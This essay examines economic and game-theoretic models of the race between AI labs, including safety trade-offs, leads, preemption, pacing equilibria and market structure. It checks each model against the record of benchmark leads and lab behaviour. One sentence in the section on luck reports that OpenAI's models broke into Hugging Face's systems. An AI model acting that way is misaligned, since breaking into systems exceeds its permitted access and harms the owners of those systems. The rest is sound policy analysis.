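In Loury's model the losers get nothing, and this winner-take-all assumption has fit AI badly so far. OpenAI held the ECI record from December 2025 to June 2026, but midway through that period Anthropic overtook it in annualized revenue. Accounting aside, this is probably partly because Anthropic is strong in particular kinds of work that a general index averages away. But under winner-take-all, a firm without the record should earn nothing, and Z.ai and MiniMax, which have never held it, also have paying customers.

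A patent protects its owner for up to 20 years, while an AI lab's lead lasts only until another lab matches it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the winner's advantage take any value from 0 to 1, with winner-take-all at one end. For the prize that comes with each new generation of models, the record suggests a value well short of winner-take-all. Most AI race models are about the prize for a final, decisive system, which could be different.

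### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong and colleagues model the race outlined earlier mathematically. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

If the AI works, the winner's payoff is 1 and every other team's is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 for how much teams mind losing to each other. If there is a disaster, every team's payoff is 0.

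Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up an expected payoff of (1 − e)s, so it prefers to lose as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is at least e, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

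For example, if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The runner-up would need a safety level below 0.3 to win, and losing is already worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it, so it doesn't try. Closer races are more dangerous because the leader chooses less safety. If the gap in capability were only 0.1, the leader's safety level would drop to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent.

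Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what each team knows. The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from their equilibrium safety levels when μ = 3 and e = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

More teams and more information generally make the race more dangerous in this model. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than skipping precautions, extra teams make the race safer because a careless, low-capability team is less likely to win. And when enmity and μ are both low, letting teams see one another's capabilities can be safer than letting them see only their own.

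### Fitting the precipice model to the leads

In the version where everyone knows all capabilities, a leader who would otherwise win by a clear margin adds precautions until it is only just ahead, because it can do so and still win. A visible lead should therefore appear only when the leader has already taken every possible precaution. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was more than six months of progress ahead of the best rival model, but OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team that May. It is hard to argue that OpenAI had taken every possible precaution, so this version fails.

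The version in which each team knows only its own capability fits the record better and is more realistic, since labs can't see their rivals' unreleased models. A team's safety in this version is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With three teams and e = 1, each team gives up a third of its capability for safety, so visible leads are two-thirds as large as the gaps in capability.

To compare the model with the record, let R be the widest possible gap in capability between two teams, measured in months of progress. The best two of three teams are R/4 apart in capability on average, so the visible lead averages R/6. The leading lab's margin has usually been between zero and eight months. If we take three months as typical, R is 18 months. The third lab should then be about six months behind the first, and in mid-August 2026 Google was between four and five months behind Anthropic. The model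 fits both the leads and the spread of capability reasonably well.

The winner in this version gives up R/4, or four and a half months, to precautions. Publicly known pauses have lasted weeks. The longest delay visible to outsiders probably came when Anthropic withheld a model of Mythos Preview's class from the public for about two months. Labs also lose time to evaluations and safeguards that outsiders can't measure, so the race model may predict only a little more caution than real labs show, or several times as much.

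The chance of disaster depends on how long it would take to achieve total safety. Four and a half months of precautions would leave a 25 percent chance of disaster if total safety took six months, and a 62 percent chance if it took a year. Nobody has measured how long it would take, and the model's forecast is worth little without that number.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues makes two predictions about precautions that can be checked against the record. The first is that more capable teams are more careful. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades fit this, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above Meta and xAI. The model predates the grades, so it was not built to match them, but rich companies under public scrutiny might score better for other reasons. The second is that precautions shrink as the field gets more crowded. The group near the frontier grew in 2024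 while companies were adopting safety frameworks, which counts against the prediction, though the later weakening of pledges to pause fits it.

The model is less useful for explaining the other facts. The number of teams is an assumption, so the model matches the small group of leaders by construction. Because capabilities are set only once, it can't produce a change of leader or a follower's lag unless a modeller draws new capabilities for each generation.

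### Populations that drift toward safe or unsafe play

Companies may just copy whatever seems to work instead of calculating an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *To regulate or not* with a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more.

A safe player needs W rounds to finish and has a cost c in each. An unsafe player avoids that cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round brings a benefit b, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize B. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. An always-unsafe player loses everything with probability p.

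The outcome depends on how far away the finish is. If B/W is much larger than b, the final prize dominates, and Han and colleagues call this the early regime. We can derive its two thresholds by ignoring b and c:

- Two safe players each expect half the prize after W rounds, or B/2W per round. Two unsafe players each expect sB/2W, multiplied by the chance 1 − p of avoiding disaster. Everyone is better off safe if p > 1 − 1/s.
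- An unsafe player who meets a safe one wins the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the safe player gets nothing. Imitation favours safety only if a safe player does better on average against an even mix of opponents. This requires 1/2 > (3/2)(1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, all players would be better off developing safely if the risk is above 33 percent, but safe play spreads only if the risk is above 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where regulation helps. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the group, and regulation could do harm.

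The share of research compute that a lab puts into safety gives a rough estimate of s. If that share is 6 percent and progress is proportional to the rest, skipping safety would speed the lab up by a factor of 100/94, or about 1.06. The thresholds are then 6 percent and 69 percent. Because the winner gets the whole prize, even a tiny speed advantage makes unsafe play spread unless that play ruins the player more than two times in three.

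In the late regime, where b is much larger than B/W, safe and copying players take over as long as the risk or the chance of getting caught is high enough. With the numbers Han and colleagues use (B = 10,000 and b = 4), b equals B/W when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. It isn't obvious which regime the AI industry is in. If the labs together earn $70 billion a year above the cost of serving customers, as roughly estimated earlier, and the finish is five years away, the industry is in the early regime only if the prize is worth far more than $350 billion. An AI that can do most work could quite possibly be worth that much, but nobody has a good estimate.

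The record doesn't look like either regime. In the model, away from the thresholds, one kind of behaviour takes over almost the whole population, whereas real developers differ a lot in their precautions, and individual labs are careful in some ways and careless in others. The copying strategy resembles the clauses in which Anthropic and OpenAI tie their safeguards to what competitors do, but Han and colleagues found that adding copying players in the early regime did not change the conditions under which safety wins.

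*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides a more direct test because its game has the same structure, with s = 1.5 and payments that match b = 4 and c = 1. The 78 percent threshold lies between the experiment's two higher risk levels, 60 and 90 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about as often at both.

The model also fits the observed leads poorly. If one lab is always safe and another always unsafe, the unsafe lab pulls further ahead every year and never loses the lead. With s = 1.5, the safe lab would be 16 months behind after four years, twice the upper end of the observed range. The gap stays within eight months only if s is below about 1.2. With s = 1.06, the gap is three months, which fits the record, but the model is still inconsistent with the nine changes of leading lab.

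### Luck and divided resources

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their set-up but let the weaker side get lucky. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and state i's performance k is its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning is

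P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin flip. If one state is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57 percent of the time when m = 1 and 95 percent when m = 10. As m approaches infinity, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When neither state knows its capability, each chooses the safety level

s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]), up to a maximum of 1,

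where η is enmity and the bracket is the probability that a state's capability, adjusted for luck, falls between 0 and μ. Without luck the bracket equals 1, and with μ = η = 1 each state chooses a safety level of one half. If luck is strong enough to lower the bracket to one half, both choose total safety, since cutting corners no longer buys much of an advantage.

Adding luck to the model fixes the problem of leaders who win only by a hair, and in a repeated version it allows the lead to change hands. But we can't infer the amount of luck from the historical record. OpenAI's 12 of 17 records imply only that m, the decisiveness of the race, multiplied by OpenAI's performance advantage is ln(12/5), or about 0.88. A large advantage in a race full of luck can give the same product as a tiny advantage in a decisive one. A modeller can choose this product to match OpenAI's share exactly, so the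 match isn't evidence for the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public can have opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners. Public information makes the race more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. Policies such as public benchmarks, embedded evaluators and compute reports would all reveal something about rivals, and whether that is good or bad in the model depends on the value of m.

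Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. This version is closer to AI, where several developers run powerful models at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while Anthropic held the public record.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the safety share more directly. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until the market exceeds a critical size, after which they race even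 though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

In the model, the safety share results from competition instead of being assumed. The prediction about splitting resources would be a good test, because the number of firms near the frontier has risen and fallen since 2023, but nobody has a yearly series of safety shares to compare it with. The total pool of resources has also grown enormously, and more resources per firm can raise or lower the risk depending on which side of the critical size the market is on. Until a modeller specifies which side it is on, almost any change in the safety share would be consistent with the model.

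### A final dash that has not begun

Defenders of these models can reply that the facts since 2022, such as chatbot revenue and benchmark records, come from the wrong period. The models describe a final dash to an AI so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage, and on this view that dash has not started. Gan, for example, calculates the effects of competition over a takeoff period, the final stretch of the race, rather than over the years since ChatGPT. Defenders can add that the models are meant to compare policies, not to make forecasts. Han and colleagues present theirs this way. They argue that models are necessary because data on the race are hard to get, and they want a baseline for evaluating regulation.

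The defence works fairly well for winner-take-all, because a lead's value depends on how fast the technology moves. If AI systems sped up AI research tenfold, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace, or about 47 ECI points. A follower might then have no time to catch up before the leader used its advantage. Present revenue can't rule this out.

Even if the record since 2022 doesn't test models of a dash for the prize, it provides two of their inputs, the leads and the number of firms at the start. If the dash began now, OpenAI and Anthropic would be nearly level in front, with Google and perhaps others within months of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a gap near zero means safety near zero, so these starting conditions would produce the model's worst case.

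The argument that a model with wrong levels can still compare policies has a similar weakness, because here the rankings depend on the levels. Regulation helps in Han and colleagues' dilemma zone and may do harm below it. Openness is safer when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. Extra resources per firm affect risk in opposite directions above and below Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical size. Choosing a policy therefore requires knowing how much speed firms gain by skipping safety, how much luck matters, and how large the market is, and the record so far is the main source for estimating these.

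Someone who uses the defence should also be able to say how we would know that the dash had started. Good signs would be leads that keep getting longer or followers who stop catching up. One possible hint came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch AI notes that this is above the earlier trend, which predicted about 168, with a 90 percent interval reaching just under 174. But Epoch's refits had raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points since September, so perhaps half of the excess comes from changes in the scale.

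The gaps between labs had not widened either, so if a dash had begun, it had not yet separated them. In October Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot with GPT-6 Astra, and that Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. By mid-November OpenAI had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

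## Models in which rivals respond to each other, checked against the record

Labs watch one another's releases and change their plans, so a model in which each lab decides once leaves out much of the race. Economists who study such reactions usually solve their models backwards, working out what firms would do near the end of the race, then what they would do a little earlier if they knew that, and so on back to the start. In these models, a threat therefore influences a rival only if the firm would carry it out.

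### Why a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* begins with two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. Research costs the same every month, and a firm that stops cannot return. Firm one starts slightly before firm two. A firm alone in the race expects a profit, but both firms expect a loss if they both keep going until the discovery.

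Suppose both firms carry on anyway. Experience makes research more promising, so each firm eventually reaches a point where it would rather continue than quit, even against an active rival. Firm one, with its head start, always reaches that point first. From then on it will never quit, and firm two leaves because it expects a loss if it stays. Both firms can foresee this, so firm two does better to drop out on the first day, however short the head start, than to pay for research it is bound to abandon.

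The follower quits because it can never become the favourite, even though it might have made the discovery first and even if its chances at any moment are almost as good as the leader's. Competition returns if the follower can become the favourite, and the 1983 paper gives two ways for this to happen.

A follower can overtake the leader through luck or because firms see each other's moves with a delay. If research has two stages and chance determines when a firm completes the first, the follower may finish that stage early and take the lead, and the former leader may then quit. In the version with a delay, each firm can take zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. The first firm to finish wins the prize, and firms that tie have equal chances of getting it.

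For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 0.5 and a sprint of two steps costs 2. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader takes a single step, the follower can sprint to tie and split the prize. If the leader sprints, it wins for certain, but a follower who expected that would quit, and the leader would then prefer a single step. Neither firm can therefore settle on one predictable choice. The follower is indifferent between quitting and sprinting when the leader takes a single step with probability p, where 5p = 2, so p is 0.4. The leader can secure 10 − 2 = 8 by sprinting. A single step earns it 10q + 5(1 − q) − 0.5, where q is the probability that the follower quits, and this equals 8 when q is 0.7.

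A follower one step behind quits 70 percent of the time and sprints otherwise, while a follower two steps behind always quits. As the delay in seeing the rival's progress shrinks towards zero, a gap of one step becomes enough to make the follower quit every time.

### The discouragement effect

Real followers can also stay in the race but try less hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) credits the 1983 paper and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) with studying how laggards become discouraged when firms can observe and respond to each other's progress.

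A race to two wins for a prize worth V shows where the discouragement comes from. In each round both players spend money, and a player's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. When the score is one each, both players have the full V at stake. Each player's best response is to spend V/4, so each expects V/2 − V/4 = V/4.

At one–nil, the leader gets V if it wins the round and falls back to a level score, worth V/4, if it loses, so it has 3V/4 at stake. The follower gets a level score if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has V/4 at stake. In this kind of contest, a player's best spending is its own stake squared times the rival's stake, divided by the square of the sum of the stakes. The winner of the opening round can therefore expect 0.672V and the loser 0.016V. Each player has 0.656V at stake at nil–nil and spends a quarter of that, 0.164V.

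| Score | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nil–nil | 0.16V each | 0.16V each | 50% |
| One each | 0.25V each | 0.25V each | 50% |
| One–nil | 0.14V | 0.05V | 25% |

The follower cuts its spending by about 70% after losing the opening round. It has little to gain from winning the next round, which would only put it in an expensive tie. The leader also spends less because it faces a weaker opponent.

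The strength of the effect depends on how the leader's research affects the follower's. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) distinguishes industries where extra investment by the leader makes the follower's effort less productive, as tends to happen under strong patents, from industries where it makes that effort more productive, as can happen when knowledge leaks out. Frontier AI looks more like the second kind, because followers learn from leaders' products and train models on their outputs. The leader can still hurt a follower by hiring its researchers or buying up chips.

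### Followers who did not quit

The record contradicts the strong version of preemption. OpenAI's o1 was more than six months of progress ahead of its nearest rival in December 2024, and neither Anthropic nor Google dropped out. The most likely reason is that the assumption of joint losses does not hold, because labs earn money from customers throughout the race and the earlier rough estimate suggested that the market could support two or three leaders. In laboratory experiments too, most followers kept investing at a gap where the theory predicts they would stop.

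The versions that include luck and delayed information fit the record better. Rivals can see each other's released models but not unreleased ones, so a lab can catch up before the leader knows. When OpenAI opened a lead of about five months in April 2026, Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview. In this theory, such secrecy helps keep the race competitive.

The evidence on larger gaps is mixed. Several Chinese start-ups stopped building foundation models, and xAI rented out data centres after it fell behind. But Meta was more than 15 months behind at the end of 2025 and was spending heavily to catch up. Since nobody knows how many months are in one "step", a modeller can choose a length that fits the dropouts or one that fits Meta. The theory fits the short leads and the small group of leaders only after the modeller has chosen a length. It has no safety variable.

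### Step-by-step innovation

In the preemption models, the contest ends when somebody wins. In models of step-by-step innovation it goes on indefinitely, and a laggard has to draw level with the leader before it can overtake. Fudenberg and Koh trace this idea to the 1983 patent-race paper and note that Aghion and co-authors put it into a model of economic growth in 2001.

In the simplest version two firms are either level or one step apart. Let n be the monthly hazard at which each of two level firms moves ahead, m the hazard at which a laggard catches up by its own research, and h the extra hazard from copying. In the long run the industry must leave the level state as often as it enters it:

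(share of time level) × 2n = (share of time apart) × (m + h)

The firms are therefore level for a fraction (m + h)/(2n + m + h) of the time. If laggards take an average of three months to catch up, and level firms stay level for an average of three months, the firms are level half the time. If copying shortens the average catch-up to one month, they are level three-quarters of the time.

Each firm chooses its research effort based on the profits in each position. Fiercer competition makes level firms try harder and laggards try less, as it did in the laboratory experiment by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues.

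This theory fits the record of short leads and fast catch-up, but much of the two-state version's fit follows from its assumptions. When the leader advances, the laggard automatically learns the old technology, so the gap can never exceed one step. The length of time the firms stay apart depends on hazard rates that the modeller sets.

The claim that a lagging lab must draw level before it can take the lead is a better test. Only two of the nine changes of leading lab pass the strict test on error intervals, and the other seven could equally be cases of drawing level. OpenAI also took two steps to regain the lead after November 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro edged past Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December, within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4 Pro went clearly ahead in March 2026.

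Google's best public model was more than six months behind the frontier on 16 October 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro leapt clearly in front on 18 November. Google may have drawn level in private first, which public scores cannot show. A second problem is that the leader in the simplest version has no reason to improve until the laggard catches up, whereas OpenAI replaced its own record-holder eight times. Versions that let leaders run several steps ahead can avoid this, but they have more hazard rates to choose. Every version assumes two firms, neither of which invests in safety.

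### Sutton: why the number of leaders stays small

Fudenberg and Koh's models start with two firms and Gan's with three, so neither can explain why there are not more. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton tried to explain how many firms an industry has. A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the industry. If this cost is fixed, the earlier break-even rule applies, and a market ten times as large has room for ten times as many firms.

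Sutton argued that this changes when customers reward quality that firms can raise by spending on research or advertising. A growing market then gives every firm a reason to spend more, and the higher cost of competing keeps out the newcomers that the larger market would otherwise attract.

A simplified version shows how market size drops out. N labs each spend x. Customers pay M a year above the cost of serving them, and a lab's share of M is its spending raised to the power a, divided by the sum of that quantity over all labs. If one lab raises its spending by 1 percent, its share grows by about a(1 − 1/N) percent. Since that share is worth M/N, labs stop raising their spending when

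x = a(1 − 1/N) × M/N

A lab breaks even only if x is at most M/N, so a(1 − 1/N) can be at most 1. If a is above 1, N can therefore be at most a/(a − 1).

| a | Most labs that can break even |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |

M does not appear in the result, so a fifty-fold increase in the market raises spending fifty-fold and leaves the number of labs unchanged. Roughly this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew fifty-fold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, and Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 90 times its 2023 level. Over the same years, the number of labs that had held the record rose from one to three. If the cost of staying at the frontier had remained at its early level, dozens of labs could have afforded it.

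Sutton's account passes this test without an assumption about the number of firms, though the power a is unmeasured and a modeller can get exactly three labs by setting it to 1.5. The number of labs stayed steady while the market grew, and the account predicts this without fitting. Another explanation is that frontier models would have become more expensive anyway, because better models need more compute whatever customers pay. Revenue and costs rose together, so four years of data cannot separate the two explanations. Investors have also covered losses that would have forced a lab out under the break-even rule.

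Sutton's account explains less about followers. It allows for a fringe of firms that spend little and sell to customers who will not pay extra for quality, and the makers of low-priced Chinese models fit that description commercially. But the account does not explain how Z.ai came within seven months of the frontier after spending about a sixteenth as much as Anthropic. A model needs to include copying to explain that, as the step-by-step model does with its parameter h.

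### RAND's widening gaps

Copying pulls rivals together, but other forces could push them apart. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, models two competing economic blocs. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which an early lead feeds on itself, so that the follower's efforts cannot close the gap. With plentiful hardware, the core of the model is two equations:

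yearly change in the technology gap = λₓ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × (technology gap) + λ_z × (deployment gap)

Both gaps are measured in logarithms, and the equations describe what happens after any initial advantage has run out. A negative λₓ means knowledge spreads and the technology gap shrinks. At −0.14, for instance, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else acted on it. The number β measures how much a bloc learns by using AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI speeds up its adoption.

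Leads widen in two cases. In the first, λₓ is positive, because better AI builds still better AI, and large enough to outweigh the decay of the deployment gap. In the second, both gaps would decay on their own, but each widens the other fast enough to overcome this, which happens when βρ is larger than λₓλ_z. With decay rates of −0.15 each, β of 0.2 and ρ of 0.4, βρ is 0.08 and λₓλ_z is only 0.0225, so the gap eventually grows at a rate of −0.15 + √0.08, or about 13 percent a year, and doubles in a little over five years.

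Sytsma uses those four numbers in a "stable gap" scenario, where the gap stays bounded because scarce hardware limits deployment. Hardware does not always stabilise the race, because a leader can reinvest its higher income in chips and data centres, deploy more widely and learn more from doing so. Financial frictions slow the growth of the gap but do not prevent it.

Only about 20 percent of the simulation runs converged. Between 39 and 62 percent ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters. He drew λₓ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so five runs in eight had a self-reinforcing technology lead from the start, and those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The simulations are therefore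 much better evidence of which conditions lead to dominance than of how likely dominance is.

Sytsma's model is about blocs, so the natural comparison is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. That lag was 14 months in the spring of 2024 and had fallen to four at some point before the end of 2025. This was faster than any catch-up in Sytsma's range, where a gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve, though part of the fall probably reflects how much the lag fluctuates. Still, recent estimates put the best follower about four to eight months behind, which shows no sign of runaway divergence.

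However, the lag estimates are too scattered to rule out a slow divergence. At 13 percent a year, a four-month lag would grow to just under seven months over four years. The unit of measurement also matters, because Sytsma's equations track the gap in AI quality, which has grown since 2024 even where the lag in months has not.

Defenders of the model can also reply that nobody has reached the threshold yet. Sytsma's model describes economies in which AI can replace human labour completely, and today's feedbacks may be weak because people still do much of the work. The numbers λₓ, β and ρ could rise as AI takes over more research. This reply is reasonable, but it means the present record can only show that the feedbacks are weak now. Sytsma recommends watching the feedbacks, including how fast deployment scales, how much income goes into hardware, and how much developers learn from use.

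β may stay modest in some fields. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) argues that user data gives a lasting advantage only when it shows what went wrong and how to fix it. Such data is easier to get in work such as coding, where a program can run tests and try again, than in work where one mistake does irreversible harm. Sytsma also considers a version in which catch-up gets stronger as the gap widens, so the two blocs settle at a large but finite distance. This fits the steady lags since 2023 better than unlimited divergence does. The RAND model assumes that developers can align and reliably deploy their AI, so it cannot be used to study safety spending or safety frameworks.

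### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk of disaster depends on how far capability exceeds safety. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g, below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a common risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

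A firm's profit rate is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Profit rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's, and equal gains by both raise both firms' profits.

Assume for simplicity that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold. Two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold can keep to speed g forever. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β), and with a discount rate r the future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their current profit rate. If they race instead, profits grow at α − β but the hazard works like extra discounting, and the future is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Keeping pace with safety is better for both when

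λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff the firms race, because a firm would do at least as well racing alone as in a joint race. A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies against a rival that always races. Giving up one unit of capability then lowers a firm's log profit by α and its cumulative hazard by at most λ/(1 − g), so racing remains its best reply as long as λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and r is 3, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing about 0.34. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring about that outcome by slowing down alone if it expects the other to keep racing. If each firm promises to pace until the other stops, and then to race forever, that threat is enough to sustain pacing.

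Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so safety research makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. When the threshold moves quickly, gaining a unit of capability relative to it takes longer, so more hazard accumulates for each unit gained.

Revenue growth gives a rough guide to the lower cutoff. Revenue rose fifty-fold in about 2.6 years, or roughly 1.5 a year in logarithms. If capability produced all of that growth, α − β would be about 1.5. With safety moving at half of full speed, the hazard would have to exceed 0.75 a year, a 53 percent annual chance of disaster, before two profit-seeking firms would slow to the pace of safety. Such growth can't last, and the model requires a discount rate above α − β. At a growth rate of 0.3, the cutoff is an annual chance of about 14 percent. Firms that also care about harm to the rest of society would slow down at lower risks.

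### Do leaders wait for followers?

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races at full speed while the leader stops advancing, or advances only as fast as safety does, until the follower catches up. The leader waits because the two can pace together once they are level. It will not wait if safety has fallen too far behind, since waiting would then mean too much danger and lost growth.

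The record shows little sign of leaders slowing down when they are ahead. In eight of the 17 changes of record-holder, OpenAI replaced its own model, so leaders have usually kept improving their models while rivals were behind. OpenAI paused in August 2026, when Anthropic held the public record, although the Astra model that prompted the pause may have been ahead in private. Anthropic kept a model of Mythos Preview's class from the public for about two months in spring 2026, but nothing indicates that it stopped developing better ones.

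Anthropic's policy resembles the model in promising to match competitors' strong safety measures if all of them have such measures. But its promise to delay applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas the leader in the model is most willing to wait when a follower is close behind, because it loses more by waiting longer.

The racing equilibrium matches the general behaviour better, but in it the lead never changes hands, because two firms that both run at full speed keep the same gap. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development, and both do better than under steady pacing. The record does show alternating leaders, but in this equilibrium they come from cooperation, and there is no sign that labs have been waiting for their turn.

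### Hidden models and mistrust

In this theory, unreleased models make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that races secretly throughout the delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if the unit is a year. With a hazard of 0.6, just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about one month. These parameters are invented, but the public's two-month wait for a model like Mythos Preview falls between the two limits, so delays of the size already seen could matter. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is above the higher cutoff and never survives if it is below the lower one. Embedded evaluators who report on internal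 models would shorten the effective delay.

Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a stop faster doesn't always help, because a firm then also loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

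Lab leaders have described this problem in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

### Gan's three labs: a built-in match in detail

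Gan's model is useful for showing how a match gets built in, because Gan labels each number as imposed, assumed or fitted. The labs choose a research share, the fraction of compute that they put into capability research, and hold it constant until the takeoff ends. They trade off two things. A month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the cumulative hazard by an amount V. Arriving a month earlier brings the final payoff forward and improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. The racing labs stop speeding up where

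V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ is how sensitive the contest is to arriving early. N multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger its speed adds.

Gan wanted three labs that put half their compute into research. At that share V is 8.3 percent a month. Three times the discount rate of 0.25 percent accounts for 0.75, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5 or so. With π set at one half and two rivals, κ must then be 0.075. A different target would have given a different κ:

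| Research share imposed | κ that produces it | Effect of a one-year head start on a lab's odds against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.061 | ×2.1 |
| 50% | 0.075 | ×2.5 |
| 75% | 0.082 | ×2.7 |

Nobody has measured κ. If it is halved, labs in the model put 8 percent of compute into research, and if it is doubled they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Both values look about as plausible as the original, so the model could have matched almost any research share. Its agreement with Anthropic's roughly 60 percent in 2025 is therefore no evidence for it.

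Gan sets the safety share at 5 percent of all compute, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute. The share falls within the wide observed range, but labs in the model cannot change it. Gan points out that if they could, they would move the compute that serves customers into safety, because revenue from customers does not enter their payoff. The safety share would then be far above anything observed.

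The model makes some predictions that Gan did not calibrate it to match. With everything else unchanged, two labs would put 11 percent of compute into research, three would put in 50 percent, and four or five 95 percent. The number of labs within six months of the frontier has moved between one and seven since May 2024, but nobody has reported swings that large in research shares. This is evidence against the baseline model, but it is not conclusive, because the data are thin and the prediction changes if each extra lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total.

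The labs in the baseline are also identical and arrive on the same day, so none leads or lags. The model leaves out catch-up as well, which might matter a great deal. If rivals could copy any advance within four months, a head start would be worth at most four months, which multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.35. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, the contest would disappear and labs would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Short lags should move the industry partway toward that pace, yet spending has kept rising.

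### What it would take to get voluntary frameworks

The leading labs published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and then weakened their promises to stop. In the preemption and step-by-step models, labs make no choice about safety, and the RAND model assumes away the safety problem. In Gan's model, labs have a fixed safety share and no reason to publish anything.

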